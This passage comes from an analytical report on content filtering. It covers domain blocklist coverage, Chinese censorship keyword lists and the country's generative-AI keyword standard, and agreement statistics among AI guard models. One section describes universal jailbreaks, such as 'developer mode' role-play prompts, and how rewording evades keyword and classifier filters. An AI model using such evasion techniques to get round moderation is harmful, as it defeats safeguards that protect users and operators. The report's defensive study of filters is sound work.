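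So the assumptions must be badly wrong. One problem is that Chao2 treats all 18 lists as equally good samples, even though the largest, LD_2, dominates the others. Suppose there are 100,000 malicious domains, and one list contains 90,000 of them while another independently contains 1,000. The lists share 900 domains and together miss 9,900. Chao2 estimates that they miss 2.2 million, whereas Lincoln-Petersen gives the exact total because it allows for lists of different sizes.

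Chao2's estimate of 530 million missed domains depends heavily on LD_2. The published counts don't show which domains LD_2 shared with other lists, but the estimate without it can be calculated for two simple cases. The other 17 lists missed an estimated 18 million or so domains if LD_2 shared none with them, and about 160 million if every shared domain was on LD_2. An estimate that can change this much when one list is removed is not much use as a measure of completeness.

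Specialisation probably inflates the estimate as well, because it makes a domain's chance of appearing vary greatly from list to list.

Some lists also include malware-generated names that nobody has registered. Kührer and colleagues calculated 15.7 million generated names for just five malware families. A list-keeper who knows the algorithm can add all of them in advance. If lists contain many unregistered names, they could hold more names than there are registered domains, which makes the 530 million figure less absurd. But the figure would then mostly count names that no criminal ever used, so it still wouldn't show how much real abuse the lists miss.

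### Turnover

Even a complete list of today's malicious domains would soon be out of date, because criminals keep replacing them. A simple model shows how complete a list can stay despite this turnover.

Suppose criminals start using a new domains a day. List-keepers find each unlisted domain at rate d, and criminals abandon domains at rate u, whether or not they are listed. The number of active unlisted domains settles where arrivals balance departures, at a / (d + u). The number of active listed domains settles at d/u times that. Coverage, the listed share of all active domains, is therefore:

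coverage = d / (d + u)

If detection takes two days on average, d is 0.5 a day. If domains stay in use for ten days on average, u is 0.1 a day, and coverage is 0.5 / 0.6 = 83%. If they stay in use for only one day, u is 1 and coverage falls to 33%.

| Average life of a domain | Average time to detect it | Steady coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2 days | 83% |
| 1 day | 2 days | 33% |
| 1 hour | 2 days | 2% |
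| 1 day | 2 hours 40 minutes | 90% |
| 1 day | 15 minutes | 99% |

Coverage depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so the list doesn't become more complete with age. With 1,000 new domains a day and 83% coverage, the list-keeper must keep adding about 833 entries a day to maintain that coverage.

*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) studied 690,502 phishing domains over 39 months. Criminals had registered about two thirds of these themselves, and the median time from registration to detection for that group was 16.3 days. Phishing domains stayed accessible for an average of 11.5 days after detection. A domain with these values would be listed for 41% of its life. This is only a rough illustration, because real values vary widely, the calculation mixes a median with an average, and criminals may register a domain well before they use it. The study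 also had no data on domains that every list missed.

Detection can be much faster or slower than this. Lim and colleagues report a detection time of 1.4 days for domains that imitated the US Postal Service. Kührer and colleagues measured how long public lists took to add malware domains after the researchers first saw them in their own tests. One group of specialised lists took no more than a week for 80% of the domains it caught, while UrlBlacklist, a general list, took more than a month for over half of its catches.

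Some phishing domains disappear quickly once someone has noticed them. *INFERMAL* (2025) reports that 768 phishing domains stayed up for an average of 70 minutes after the researchers complained to registrars, the companies that sell domains. Domains they didn't report lasted about as long, 61 minutes on average. One explanation in the study is that registrars already subscribe to good abuse feeds. If so, these domains came down quickly because they were listed, and unlisted domains may last much longer.

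Fast takedowns can make a list look worse than it is. Suppose that, on average, unlisted domains last ten days and detection takes two, and that listed domains go offline within an hour. The list would eventually include 83% of all malicious domains. But a researcher who checks the domains active at a given moment would find only about 2% of them on the list, because most of the listed ones have already gone offline.

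These percentages don't measure how many people a list protects, because a phishing site may do most of its damage on its first day, before anyone lists it. Lim and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that 75% of victims may reach a malicious site before blocklists include it.

Attackers can also offset faster detection by replacing their domains sooner. If list-keepers cut their detection time from two days to half a day, coverage of ten-day domains rises from 83% to 95%. But if criminals then replace their domains every two and a half days, coverage falls back to 83%. Metcalf and Spring predict that quick sharing of indicators would drive attackers to use new infrastructure for every attack. In *Modeling Malicious Domain Name Take-down Dynamics*, Spring represents the contest with a modified version of Lanchester's equations, which describe how two armies wear each other down. How often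 attackers can replace their domains depends on what each replacement costs them.

### Wordings, techniques and topics

Prompts are an extreme case of turnover because people may use an exact wording only once. If no wording is ever reused, a blocklist that adds each harmful wording after its first use blocks nothing. If people use a wording 1,000 times and the list-keeper adds it after the tenth, the list blocks the other 990 uses, or 99%. For prompts, how many times people reuse a wording matters more than how many days old it is.

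If each of ten words in a harmful request has two acceptable substitutes, the request can be written in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways. A list of 10,000 exact wordings would cover at most 17% of them, and the request could also be translated or put in a different order. But one pattern that accepts any of the three options in each position would cover all 59,049, because it describes the request more generally.

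| What the filter describes | Example | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| An exact wording | One particular request for a poison recipe | Almost any rewording |
| A technique | Telling a chatbot to act as if it were in an unrestricted "developer mode" | A switch to a different technique |
| A topic | Making poisonous gas | New dangers, which are much rarer |

Jailbreak techniques seem to last long enough for a filter to keep up. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. They focused on universal jailbreaks, which are texts that people can reuse with any harmful request. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first but 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then retrained a classifier every week on its own earlier decisions, with no new human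 labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%.

The turnover model doesn't fit this classifier exactly, because the classifier can recognise variants it has never seen. But the result supports the same general point. Universal jailbreaks changed slowly enough between weekly updates that the classifier could label most new ones correctly and learn from them, though it still needed the updates.

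This is a fairly favourable test. The researchers excluded jailbreaks written for a single harmful request, and they assumed that attackers didn't know about the classifier or try to get around it. Many of the prompts came from a website where users voted for the jailbreaks that worked, and the researchers sampled popular ones more often. The dataset therefore can't be used to measure how often people reuse an exact wording in ordinary traffic. It also provides little evidence about a determined attacker who invents a new technique and keeps it private.

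Piet and colleagues also tried to catch unfamiliar techniques by identifying jailbreaks by their effect. Their system separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request, attaches it to several other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. This method doesn't depend on wording, and it found some attacks that the retrained classifier missed. But it was less accurate overall, missing 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 0.2% for the retrained classifier.

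With domains too, a list-keeper who waits to see each name that a malware program generates will always be late, but one who has worked out the algorithm can list names before anyone uses them. Kührer and colleagues tested names that five malware families would generate over the following month. Norton's list already contained at least 94.5% of the names for each of three families, 46.5% for a fourth and none for the fifth. Over more than two years, the 15 public lists had included less than 1.2% of the names from the same five families.

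A more general description doesn't always work better. Metcalf and Spring tested 17 detectors that try to recognise generated domain names from their letters, without knowing the algorithm that produced them. All had blind spots, and they did badly on names made from ordinary words. False alarms were also a problem. In one of their examples, 334 of 10,000 domains come from the Cryptolocker malware family, and a detector that is fairly good at recognising them produces about 660 alerts, half of them wrong.

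Topic filters face this problem too. A filter that blocks every question about poisonous gas might need few new entries for years, but it would also block a parent asking about cleaning products. To let the parent through, the filter has to classify requests by purpose, which people can disguise as easily as they can change their wording. A list of exact wordings has almost no chance of converging. A filter that describes techniques can maintain high coverage if its operators update it faster than the techniques change. A topic filter may eventually need few additions, but its coverage then depends on how well it classifies each request.

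## Keyword lists for language: separate lists, missed meanings and blocked innocents

People rarely repeat a whole prompt, but they often reuse individual words, so one entry in a keyword filter can catch many prompts. Chinese software provides an unusual chance to check whether independent word lists overlap more than lists of malicious domains do. Companies in China must block the same broad kinds of content, and some include their word list in the app, where researchers can read it.

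Chinese law makes companies responsible for what their users post, and officials can fine them or revoke their licences. Some of the banned topics are vague, such as disrupting social order. Many of the listed words concern political speech that is legal in most democracies, so the lists are useful as evidence of how word lists work, but not as a guide to what an AI provider should block.

### Reading the lists inside Chinese apps

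Many earlier researchers studied Chinese censorship by posting suspicious words and seeing which disappeared, so they could only find words they thought to try. In *Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2015) reverse-engineered the software of four video platforms popular for karaoke: YY, 9158, Sina Show and GuaGua. These apps filtered chat messages on the user's own device, so each had to contain its keyword list or download it. Some lists were in plain text, while one of Sina Show's was encrypted. The researchers recovered complete lists from these apps, but couldn't for three other platforms that filtered messages on company servers.

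They collected 42 lists containing 17,547 different keywords. The largest, from YY, had 13,242, while GuaGua's had 58. They compared lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of keywords two lists share divided by the number of different keywords on the two lists together. Two lists of 1,000 keywords that share 100 have a similarity of 100/1,900, or about 5%.

As with domains, lists of very different sizes can score low on similarity even when they overlap heavily. If all 58 of GuaGua's words were on YY's largest list, the similarity would still be only 0.4%. The researchers also calculated how much of the smaller list was on the larger one. By both measures, lists from different companies mostly had little in common. The exception was GuaGua, whose list was a near copy, with one extra keyword, of a 2004 list that came with Sina UC, an older chat program. GuaGua's founders had worked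 for the company behind that program. An earlier comparison of Sina UC with TOM-Skype, a Chinese version of Skype, found that only 3% of 4,256 keywords were on both programs' lists.

The platforms agreed more on subjects than on words. All four platforms blocked terms about sex, Communist Party officials and Falun Gong, a banned religious movement. But Falun Gong was GuaGua's only political subject, and its list had no keywords about current or historical events. YY had 2,535 keywords about events, over 90% of them about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

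### Who chooses the words

Because the platforms' lists differed, Knockel and colleagues concluded that officials issue general directives and leave companies some freedom in carrying them out, rather than giving every company the same list. Four platforms were too few to test other explanations, such as different instructions from different local governments, so the researchers turned to mobile games.

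Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata (2017), in *Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Keyword Censorship via Mobile Games*, searched 836 games and extracted 132 keyword lists from 113 of them. They scored the similarity of each pair of lists and tested whether games with something in common had more similar lists. Many games in this sample shared no publisher or developer with any other game, so the researchers repeated the test on 167 lists from 129 games by a few popular publishers and developers.

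| What two games have in common | Correlation with list similarity, first sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Publisher | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Similar approval date | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| Developer's city | −0.01 | – |
| Publisher's city | −0.01 | – |
| Genre | −0.01 | – |

Only the developer and the publisher predicted similarity between keyword lists in both samples. Citizen Lab's *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017), a summary by the University of Toronto group behind these studies, quotes Knockel as saying responsibility for choosing what to censor "is really just pushed down" from the government.

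The evidence for this is good but indirect. The correlations are weak, but partly because most pairs of games have different developers, which limits how high the correlation can be. Game companies must also submit their keyword lists to regulators, so officials could demand additions without handing out a list of their own. Comparing the finished lists would not necessarily reveal those demands.

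Individual programmers keep such lists too. For *The effect of information controls on developers in China*, Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and Ruan (2018) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,054 Chinese keyword lists with 215,007 different keywords. About half the lists were exact copies of others, and the 524 distinct lists overlapped very little. An average list had 2,128 keywords, or 1% of the total. The researchers could not explain where the lists came from, since most seemed too long for one person to write and too different to have a common source.

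The lists did share a small core of keywords. The word "Falun" was on 65% of them, and the twentieth most common keyword was on 56%. These shares are probably higher than they would be for Chinese keyword lists in general, because the researchers had searched GitHub for words from lists they already knew. Still, it is plausible that programmers agree on the most notorious words and differ on the rest.

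### How quickly the words change

Rambert, Weinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Chinese Wall or Swiss Cheese?*, studied the keywords blocked by the Great Firewall, China's national internet filter. Censors had replaced over 85% of them since 2014. The keywords that remained concerned permanently sensitive topics, while the new ones referred to recent events and controversies. The national list also did not match those in Chinese chat apps, so even the state's filter does not set a common standard.

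A list of this kind has to keep growing as new events make the news. In the spring of 2015, Knockel and colleagues checked three of the video platforms for updates every hour. YY updated its main list 21 times in 99 days, and 9158 updated its chat list eight times in 82 days. Sina Show made no updates after the checks began, and GuaGua's app couldn't download updates. On 23 April, YY added the names of Chinese Christian songs to another list, possibly because of a controversy over church demolitions, and removed them a week later.

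### China's recommended minimum of 10,000 keywords

Chinese regulators have since extended keyword lists to chatbots. In February 2024, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The document covers AI services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and China's standards agency issued a national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November.

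Both documents contain the widely reported figure of 10,000 keywords, along with more detailed targets:

- The keyword library should have at least 10,000 entries.
- It should include at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks that concern "socialist core values", such as subversion, terrorism and obscenity.
- It should include at least 100 keywords for each of nine kinds of discrimination, such as discrimination by ethnicity, gender or age.
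- Providers should update it at least once a week.

These numbers are recommendations. In the Chinese text of TC260's document, the requirements to cover the 17 risks and update the library promptly use the word for "must", while the numbers use the weaker "should". A provider can miss a recommended item and still receive a clean overall assessment. The national standard drops the weaker word, but SAMR put the numbers in an appendix that is for reference only. The standard as a whole is also formally voluntary, though companies that need official approval may well treat the numbers as binding.

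The minimums for the 17 risks add up to 2,500 keywords (8 × 200 + 9 × 100), so providers can choose the other 7,500 freely. The document lists 14 further risks, including infringement of privacy and disclosure of trade secrets, that have no keyword minimum. This makes sense, because a leaked trade secret may not contain any particular word.

Targets like these can rule out a list as minimal as GuaGua's, which had 58 entries and no updates. They force providers to consider each of the 17 risks and make it harder to abandon a list after launch. But they don't ensure that the list catches much. YY's main list in 2015 would have met the size target and, on average, the update target, yet about a third of YY's keywords, excluding web addresses, concerned Tiananmen. Two providers could also meet every target without having any keywords in common. Adding one word a week would satisfy the update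 target, even if users had invented a hundred new expressions in the meantime.

Coverage needs a separate test, and the Chinese documents include one. Providers write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then test it on at least 300 of each. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. A strength of this test is that it measures both kinds of error. But because the provider writes the questions, the results are little guide to how the model handles expressions the provider has never come across. A model can also pass while still making some errors. In a separate test, the national standard allows up to 10% of the model's answers to contain one of the 31 listed risks.

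The national standard shows that AI services still use keyword filters. Providers must use keywords, classifiers or similar methods to screen what users type. For models that run on the user's device, SAMR tells providers to check the output with keyword libraries or similar technology, and to update those libraries whenever the device is online. Microsoft's customers can still add their own word lists to its classifiers. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the Chinese standard, thinks fierce competition among Chinese AI companies makes it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

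### Why matching words misses harmful text

A typical keyword filter first standardizes the text, for example by converting capitals to lower case, but it doesn't analyze what the text means, so it can miss harmful text and block harmless text.

| Entry on the list | Harmful text that it misses | Harmless text that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| kill | "murder my flatmate" | "kill a frozen program", "improve my skills" |
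| bomb | "an explosive device" | "a bath bomb recipe" |
| A politician's name | An insulting nickname | A school essay about the politician |

Whether the nickname in the last row counts as harmful depends on who runs the filter, since a Chinese censor might want to block it and most other operators would not.

Synonyms are the simplest problem, because most ideas have several names and people can invent new ones. The Chinese lists contain many examples. Knockel and colleagues found entries for "Steamed Bun Xi", a nickname for China's leader Xi Jinping, and for similar-sounding misspellings of his name. The game lists include "a person who is unable to receive the award", which refers to Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. List-keepers presumably added many of these only after noticing that people were already using them.

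People who sell illegal goods also need names that customers recognise but filters miss. *How to Learn Klingon Without a Dictionary* (2017) describes an automated search for this jargon on Baidu, China's largest search engine. The system uses a term's search results to determine whether it is suspicious, then uses related searches to find more terms. This works because buyers often try several similar terms to find what they want. The method is good for finding jargon that many buyers use, but it would work poorly for a phrase that one person makes up for a single conversation with a chatbot.

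Spelling adds more variants. A filter can undo some predictable changes before matching, such as by converting traditional Chinese characters to simplified ones, but its operator has to anticipate each kind of change. Other languages add to the work. YY's main list included some Uyghur keywords in Arabic script, which the researchers had not seen on earlier lists. SAMR's standard recommends test questions in every language a service supports but does not recommend the same for the keyword library, so a provider could follow the advice with 10,000 Chinese keywords and none in English.

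A better keyword list doesn't help when the harm comes from context. Someone might ask a chatbot about a dangerous substance and then write, "How much would I need for the whole building?" Every word in the second message is ordinary. A filter that reads the whole conversation could find the substance's name in the first message, but it would also find that name in a conversation about workplace safety.

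### Why it blocks innocent text

Some false alarms come from ignoring where words begin and end. A filter that searches for "kill" anywhere in a text will also flag "skills". Matching only whole words fixes this in English but misses "killing" unless someone adds it to the list. Chinese is harder to filter because it is written without spaces between words, so a listed string can appear by accident where one word ends and the next begins.

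Other false alarms come from words that are usually harmless. Several of the 20 most common keywords in Knockel and colleagues' GitHub collection name body parts, including the ordinary anatomical terms for the penis and the vagina. A health app that used one of these lists could block patients who describe their symptoms. YY's list included "APEC", the name of an international summit, so it would block both news reports and jokes about the summit.

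An attempt to catch more evasions can block even more innocent messages. The 9158 app replaced every English letter in a message with an asterisk if the message contained six or more. The company probably wanted to block web addresses, since its keywords included "http", "www" and "com", but the rule made it nearly impossible to chat in English. The entry for Liu Xiaobo has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It consists of ordinary words, so it would also match a sentence about an actor who missed a ceremony.

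False alarms also add up as a list grows. Suppose each entry appears in a fraction q of harmless messages, and the list has k entries. If the entries appear independently, the share of harmless messages that the filter blocks is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If a filter has 10,000 entries and each appears in one harmless message in a million, it blocks about 1% of harmless messages. If each appears in one in 100,000, it blocks 9.5%. The rate stays below 5% only if each entry appears in no more than about one harmless message in 195,000. Real words tend to occur together rather than independently, which lowers these rates somewhat, but a single everyday word can push the rate to 5% by itself. Adding entries can never reduce the false positive rate, so a keyword list that keeps growing towards full coverage will block more and more harmless text unless someone also removes entries.

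The best-known measurement of this damage concerns C4, a large collection of web text that Google built for training language models. Google removed every page that contained any word on a public list of obscene and other "bad" words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by content. The mostly sexual groups held only 31% of the documents. Other groups contained text about medicine, science, law and politics.

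The list also affected some people's writing far more than others'. Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model and found that the filter had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in White-aligned English. The filter was also especially likely to remove documents that mentioned gay or lesbian people, and many of those it removed were neither sexual nor offensive. These rates can't be applied directly to a chatbot, because web pages are much longer than most prompts and so are more likely to contain a listed word. But they show that a crude word list can make most of its errors on particular groups, which an average false positive rate would hide.

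### What keyword lists do well

Keyword lists are very fast and need little computation. A standard method, the Aho-Corasick algorithm, looks for all the entries in a single pass through the text, so checking for 10,000 words takes hardly longer than checking for 100. This makes keyword filters practical on a phone that has little computing power to spare for a second model.

They are also easy to inspect and correct. An operator can see which entry blocked a message and delete it, as YY did when it removed the Christian songs. Changing how a classifier treats a particular phrase may require new training data, and the change can affect its other decisions. An auditor given the list can also read every entry. But the list would also help anyone trying to get past the filter, and if a company puts it inside an app, anyone with the skill to take the app apart can read it.

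Word lists work best when the exact characters matter. Of the 17,143 keywords in active use on the four video platforms, 7,371 (43%) were web addresses or parts of them. A scammer's web address has no synonyms, and people have little innocent reason to type it, so exact matching rarely misses it or blocks innocent text. The same is true of phone numbers and email addresses used in scams, and lists of file hashes work similarly for known images. All of these lists still need updating as old entries fall out of use and new ones appear.

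## How far classifier filters agree with one another

Blocklists differ partly because the people who maintain them monitor different parts of the internet. A classifier can classify text its developers never saw, so two companies could train classifiers on entirely different examples and still block mostly the same requests.

Researchers have tested how far classifier filters agree by running several guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, on the same texts. The sets of texts that different guards flag overlap far more than domain blocklists do, where about 96% of entries appear on only one list. But two guards still often disagree about texts that at least one of them flags.

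### Measuring agreement when most texts are harmless

Suppose two filters check the same 1,000 texts. Each flags 100, and 40 of these are the same.

| | Filter B flags | Filter B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A flags | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Filter A passes | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The filters agree on 880 texts, or 88%. This sounds impressive, but two filters that each flagged 100 texts at random would agree on about 82%. They would both flag 1% of the texts (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

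κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two filters agree on 88% of texts, and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so their kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. Someone who studies blocklists would describe the same result as 75% non-overlap, because 120 of the 160 texts flagged by at least one filter were flagged by only one.

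If both filters flag the same share f of texts, the share of one filter's flags that the other also flags is:

f + κ(1 − f)

In the example, the overlap is 0.1 + 0.33 × 0.9 ≈ 0.4. When flags are rare, the overlap is close to kappa. Two filters with a kappa of 0.6 that each flag 0.1% of traffic would share about 60% of their flags.

We can place blocklists on this scale by treating every registered domain as an item that both lists have judged. Kappa is then roughly the number of shared entries divided by the average size of the two lists. The two expensive vendors shared 4% of their combined domains, and each list held on average 52% of the combined set, so their kappa is about 0.08. Kappa is about 0.16 for the closest pair among the three free lists from June 2025.

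### Guard models on web sentences

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared seven filters on about 308,000 English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Four were pretraining filters, which developers use to remove text before training a language model. Two of these are a list of slurs and the list of sexual vocabulary that Google used to clean C4. The other two are classifiers for toxic or abusive language.

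The remaining three were guard models of similar size: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which comes from an academic safety benchmark.

| Filters compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.60 |
| Qwen3Guard and the sexual word list | 0.50 |
| MD-Judge and the sexual word list | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard and MD-Judge | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard | 0.30 |
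| Llama Guard and the sexual word list | 0.25 |

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each agreed more with a simple word list than with Llama Guard. This may be because much of the unsafe material in the sample was sexual and used obvious words. The other three pretraining filters agreed only weakly with any of the guards.

No pretraining filter flagged 257,210 of the sentences. The guards labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 of these unsafe, mostly for different reasons.

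| Guard | Most common reasons, as shares of its unsafe verdicts |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Intellectual property (35%), privacy (34%), indiscriminate weapons (7%) |
| MD-Judge | Representation and toxicity (75%), socioeconomic harms (12%), information and safety (10%) |
| Qwen3Guard | Non-violent illegal acts (24%), politically sensitive topics (23%), sexual content (20%) |

Two guards can flag the same sentence for different reasons. For example, one could flag an offer of pirated software as an intellectual property violation and another as an illegal act. But the guards must still disagree on many sentences, because their total numbers of flags differ so much. Even if the guard with the most flags caught everything that the guard with the fewest caught, 64% of the first guard's flags would be on sentences the second didn't flag.

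Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences and agreed on 85% of them (kappa 0.46). If both removed about the same number, each removed roughly one sentence in six, and the other student also removed just over half of those.

The agreement of 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard doesn't show that they are more consistent than people. Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the filters disagreed on them, and these were probably hard for people too. They also asked people whether to remove the text, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it, whereas the guards only label text as safe or unsafe. For the same reasons, we can't treat the 91.3% of flagged text that the students kept as a false positive rate.

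The study's text also differs from what a chatbot's filter usually checks. The researchers selected text that mentioned gender or place of origin, and most of it was not a request. A guard built for conversations might classify an isolated line from an advertisement erratically but agree well with other guards on actual prompts.

### Guard models on chatbot answers

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) measures agreement on a task closer to an output filter's job. It gave 346 harmful questions to five small, freely downloadable models, sometimes with relevant or irrelevant Wikipedia articles attached. Three guards then classified the nearly 7,000 responses. Llama Guard 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66. Google's ShieldGemma agreed less with each of them, at 0.47 and 0.48.

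The guards flagged fairly similar shares of the responses overall, but the shares for particular subjects differed greatly.

| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
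| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma checks only for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content, so it makes sense that it let through almost every answer about fraud. Letting them through isn't really a mistake by ShieldGemma's own standard, but it leaves a gap for a bank that relies on ShieldGemma alone.

The published rates and kappas are enough to estimate how often all three guards flagged the same response. They imply that Llama Guard and WildGuard both flagged about 12.1% of responses, ShieldGemma and WildGuard about 10.5%, and Llama Guard and ShieldGemma about 8.6%. These shares add up to roughly 31.1%, which counts a response once if exactly two guards flagged it and three times if all three did. At least two guards flagged 17.4% of responses. The difference of 13.7 points is twice the share that all three flagged, so all three flagged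 about 6.9% of responses.

| Number of guards that flagged the response | Share of all responses | Share of flagged responses |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 6.9% | 26% |
| Exactly two | 10.5% | 40% |
| Exactly one | 9.0% | 34% |

About a third of the flagged responses were flagged by only one guard. By comparison, 93% of the domains on the three free blocklists were on only one list, and fewer than one in 1,000 were on all three. The guards' test was fairly easy, however, because the requests for harmful information were undisguised. The guards might agree less on answers to jailbreaks.

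### Moderators with very different error rates

When one filter flags far more texts than another, the two must disagree about many of them, even if nobody has published a direct comparison. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) ran six general-purpose language models and four guards on the same set of about 1,400 texts, half harmful and half harmless, from seven public safety datasets.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged 10% of the harmless texts and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Half the texts were harmless and half were harmful, so these gaps of 75 and 46 percentage points mean that the two models disagreed on at least 61% of all the texts, compared with about 50% if each had labelled them by coin flip.

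Neither of these models is a dedicated filter. Their verdicts also depended heavily on the format of the question. Each model had to answer (A) to flag a text or (B) to pass it. When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false positive rate fell from 97% to 33% on a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, and OLMo's rose from 3% to 73% on a set of everyday moral judgments.

The four guards had lower false positive rates, but the share of harmful texts they missed varied widely.

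| Guard | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% |

WildGuard caught 89.1% of the harmful texts and Aegis caught 83.3%, so at least 72% of the texts must have been caught by both. WildGuard and ShieldGemma must have disagreed on at least 39% of the texts. The results for WildGuard and Aegis are probably somewhat inflated, because each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the test sets.

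Commercial services can differ just as much. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on hate speech in 2024. On 50,000 online comments, half of them toxic, Google's text moderation service flagged 58.4% of the harmless comments and missed 1.8% of the toxic ones. Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, flagged 3.3% and missed 20.9%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 37% of the comments. Providers may have changed these services since then.

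In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences that combined the same phrases with the names of 125 groups. For the hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for a moderation service from the French company Mistral. The systems' scores don't all mean the same thing, so this gap doesn't translate directly into different decisions. A more informative result is that the systems' scores varied less for insults about race or sexual orientation than for the same insults about people's education or interests, perhaps because there is more agreement that hate speech rules should cover race and sexual orientation.

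### Different definitions of harm

Llama Guard's developers used 14 risk categories based on Meta's usage policy, while MD-Judge's developers used 66 categories in six broad domains. A longer list can divide the same subjects more finely without covering more of them. But when one policy includes copyright and another doesn't, their filters will disagree about pirated software even if each applies its own policy correctly.

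Safety datasets have the same problem. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) tried to combine nine of them under 15 categories. Directly translating the old labels caused mismatches, so the paper relabelled everything.

Filters can also disagree about where the boundary lies within a category. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares Llama Guard's verdicts on 5,040 model responses with those of a judge based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Qwen judge flagged general explanations of how to pick locks, which Llama Guard passed because they weren't direct instructions for an attack. Llama Guard flagged some refusals, such as a model saying it couldn't help make a gun untraceable, because they mentioned a dangerous topic. Most people would probably call it a mistake to flag those refusals, but whether the lock-picking explanations should be flagged depends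 on the policy.

Filters also differ in how they treat slurs. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where Fasching and Lelkes work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the targeted group, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. The stricter rule might suit a children's website but might not suit a forum where people reclaim slurs.

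Because definitions differ, a guard's measured accuracy depends on who labelled the test. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama Guard 4 matched 94% of the labels in one dataset but only 50% in another. On ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, none of the 21 systems and configurations tested matched more than 77%. Some of the labels may be wrong and some of the texts may be hard to classify, but as with blocklists, there is no neutral set of labels to check against.

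### Thresholds, training data and chance

Two filters can rank texts in the same order and still disagree about which to block. Suppose a company runs two copies of one classifier and sets the first to flag 5% of texts and the second 15%. The second copy flags everything the first does, yet their kappa is only 0.46, about the same as the kappa between ShieldGemma and the other guards in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test.

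Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), who built a test of moderation at different levels of strictness, point out that platforms vary in how conservatively they define harm and enforce rules against it, and that their standards change over time.

Hartmann and colleagues' results suggest that thresholds matter in practice. On a set of mostly subtle hate speech, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Yet it would score a randomly chosen hateful statement above a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful statements but also raised more false alarms. Operators can reduce disagreement caused by thresholds by adjusting them, which requires no new training data.

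Training data explains other differences. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request could be about misleading investors. A guard trained on little financial text may miss this. Choi and colleagues trained a guard on about 57,000 examples, a third of them from finance, medicine and law, and it beat WildGuard on a test of material from those fields.

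Guards can also learn misleading shortcuts. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Reconstructed* that several guards reacted strongly to the phrase "credit card details", and that moving the phrase within a prompt could reverse the verdict.

Shared training data can make filters agree more than they otherwise would. Choi and colleagues used examples from a public dataset called Aegis 2.0, as did Lek and colleagues. Choi and colleagues also used labels from OpenAI's moderation service to select some of their real conversations. Two filters that learned from the same labels may repeat the same mistakes, as blocklists can when they import entries from one another.

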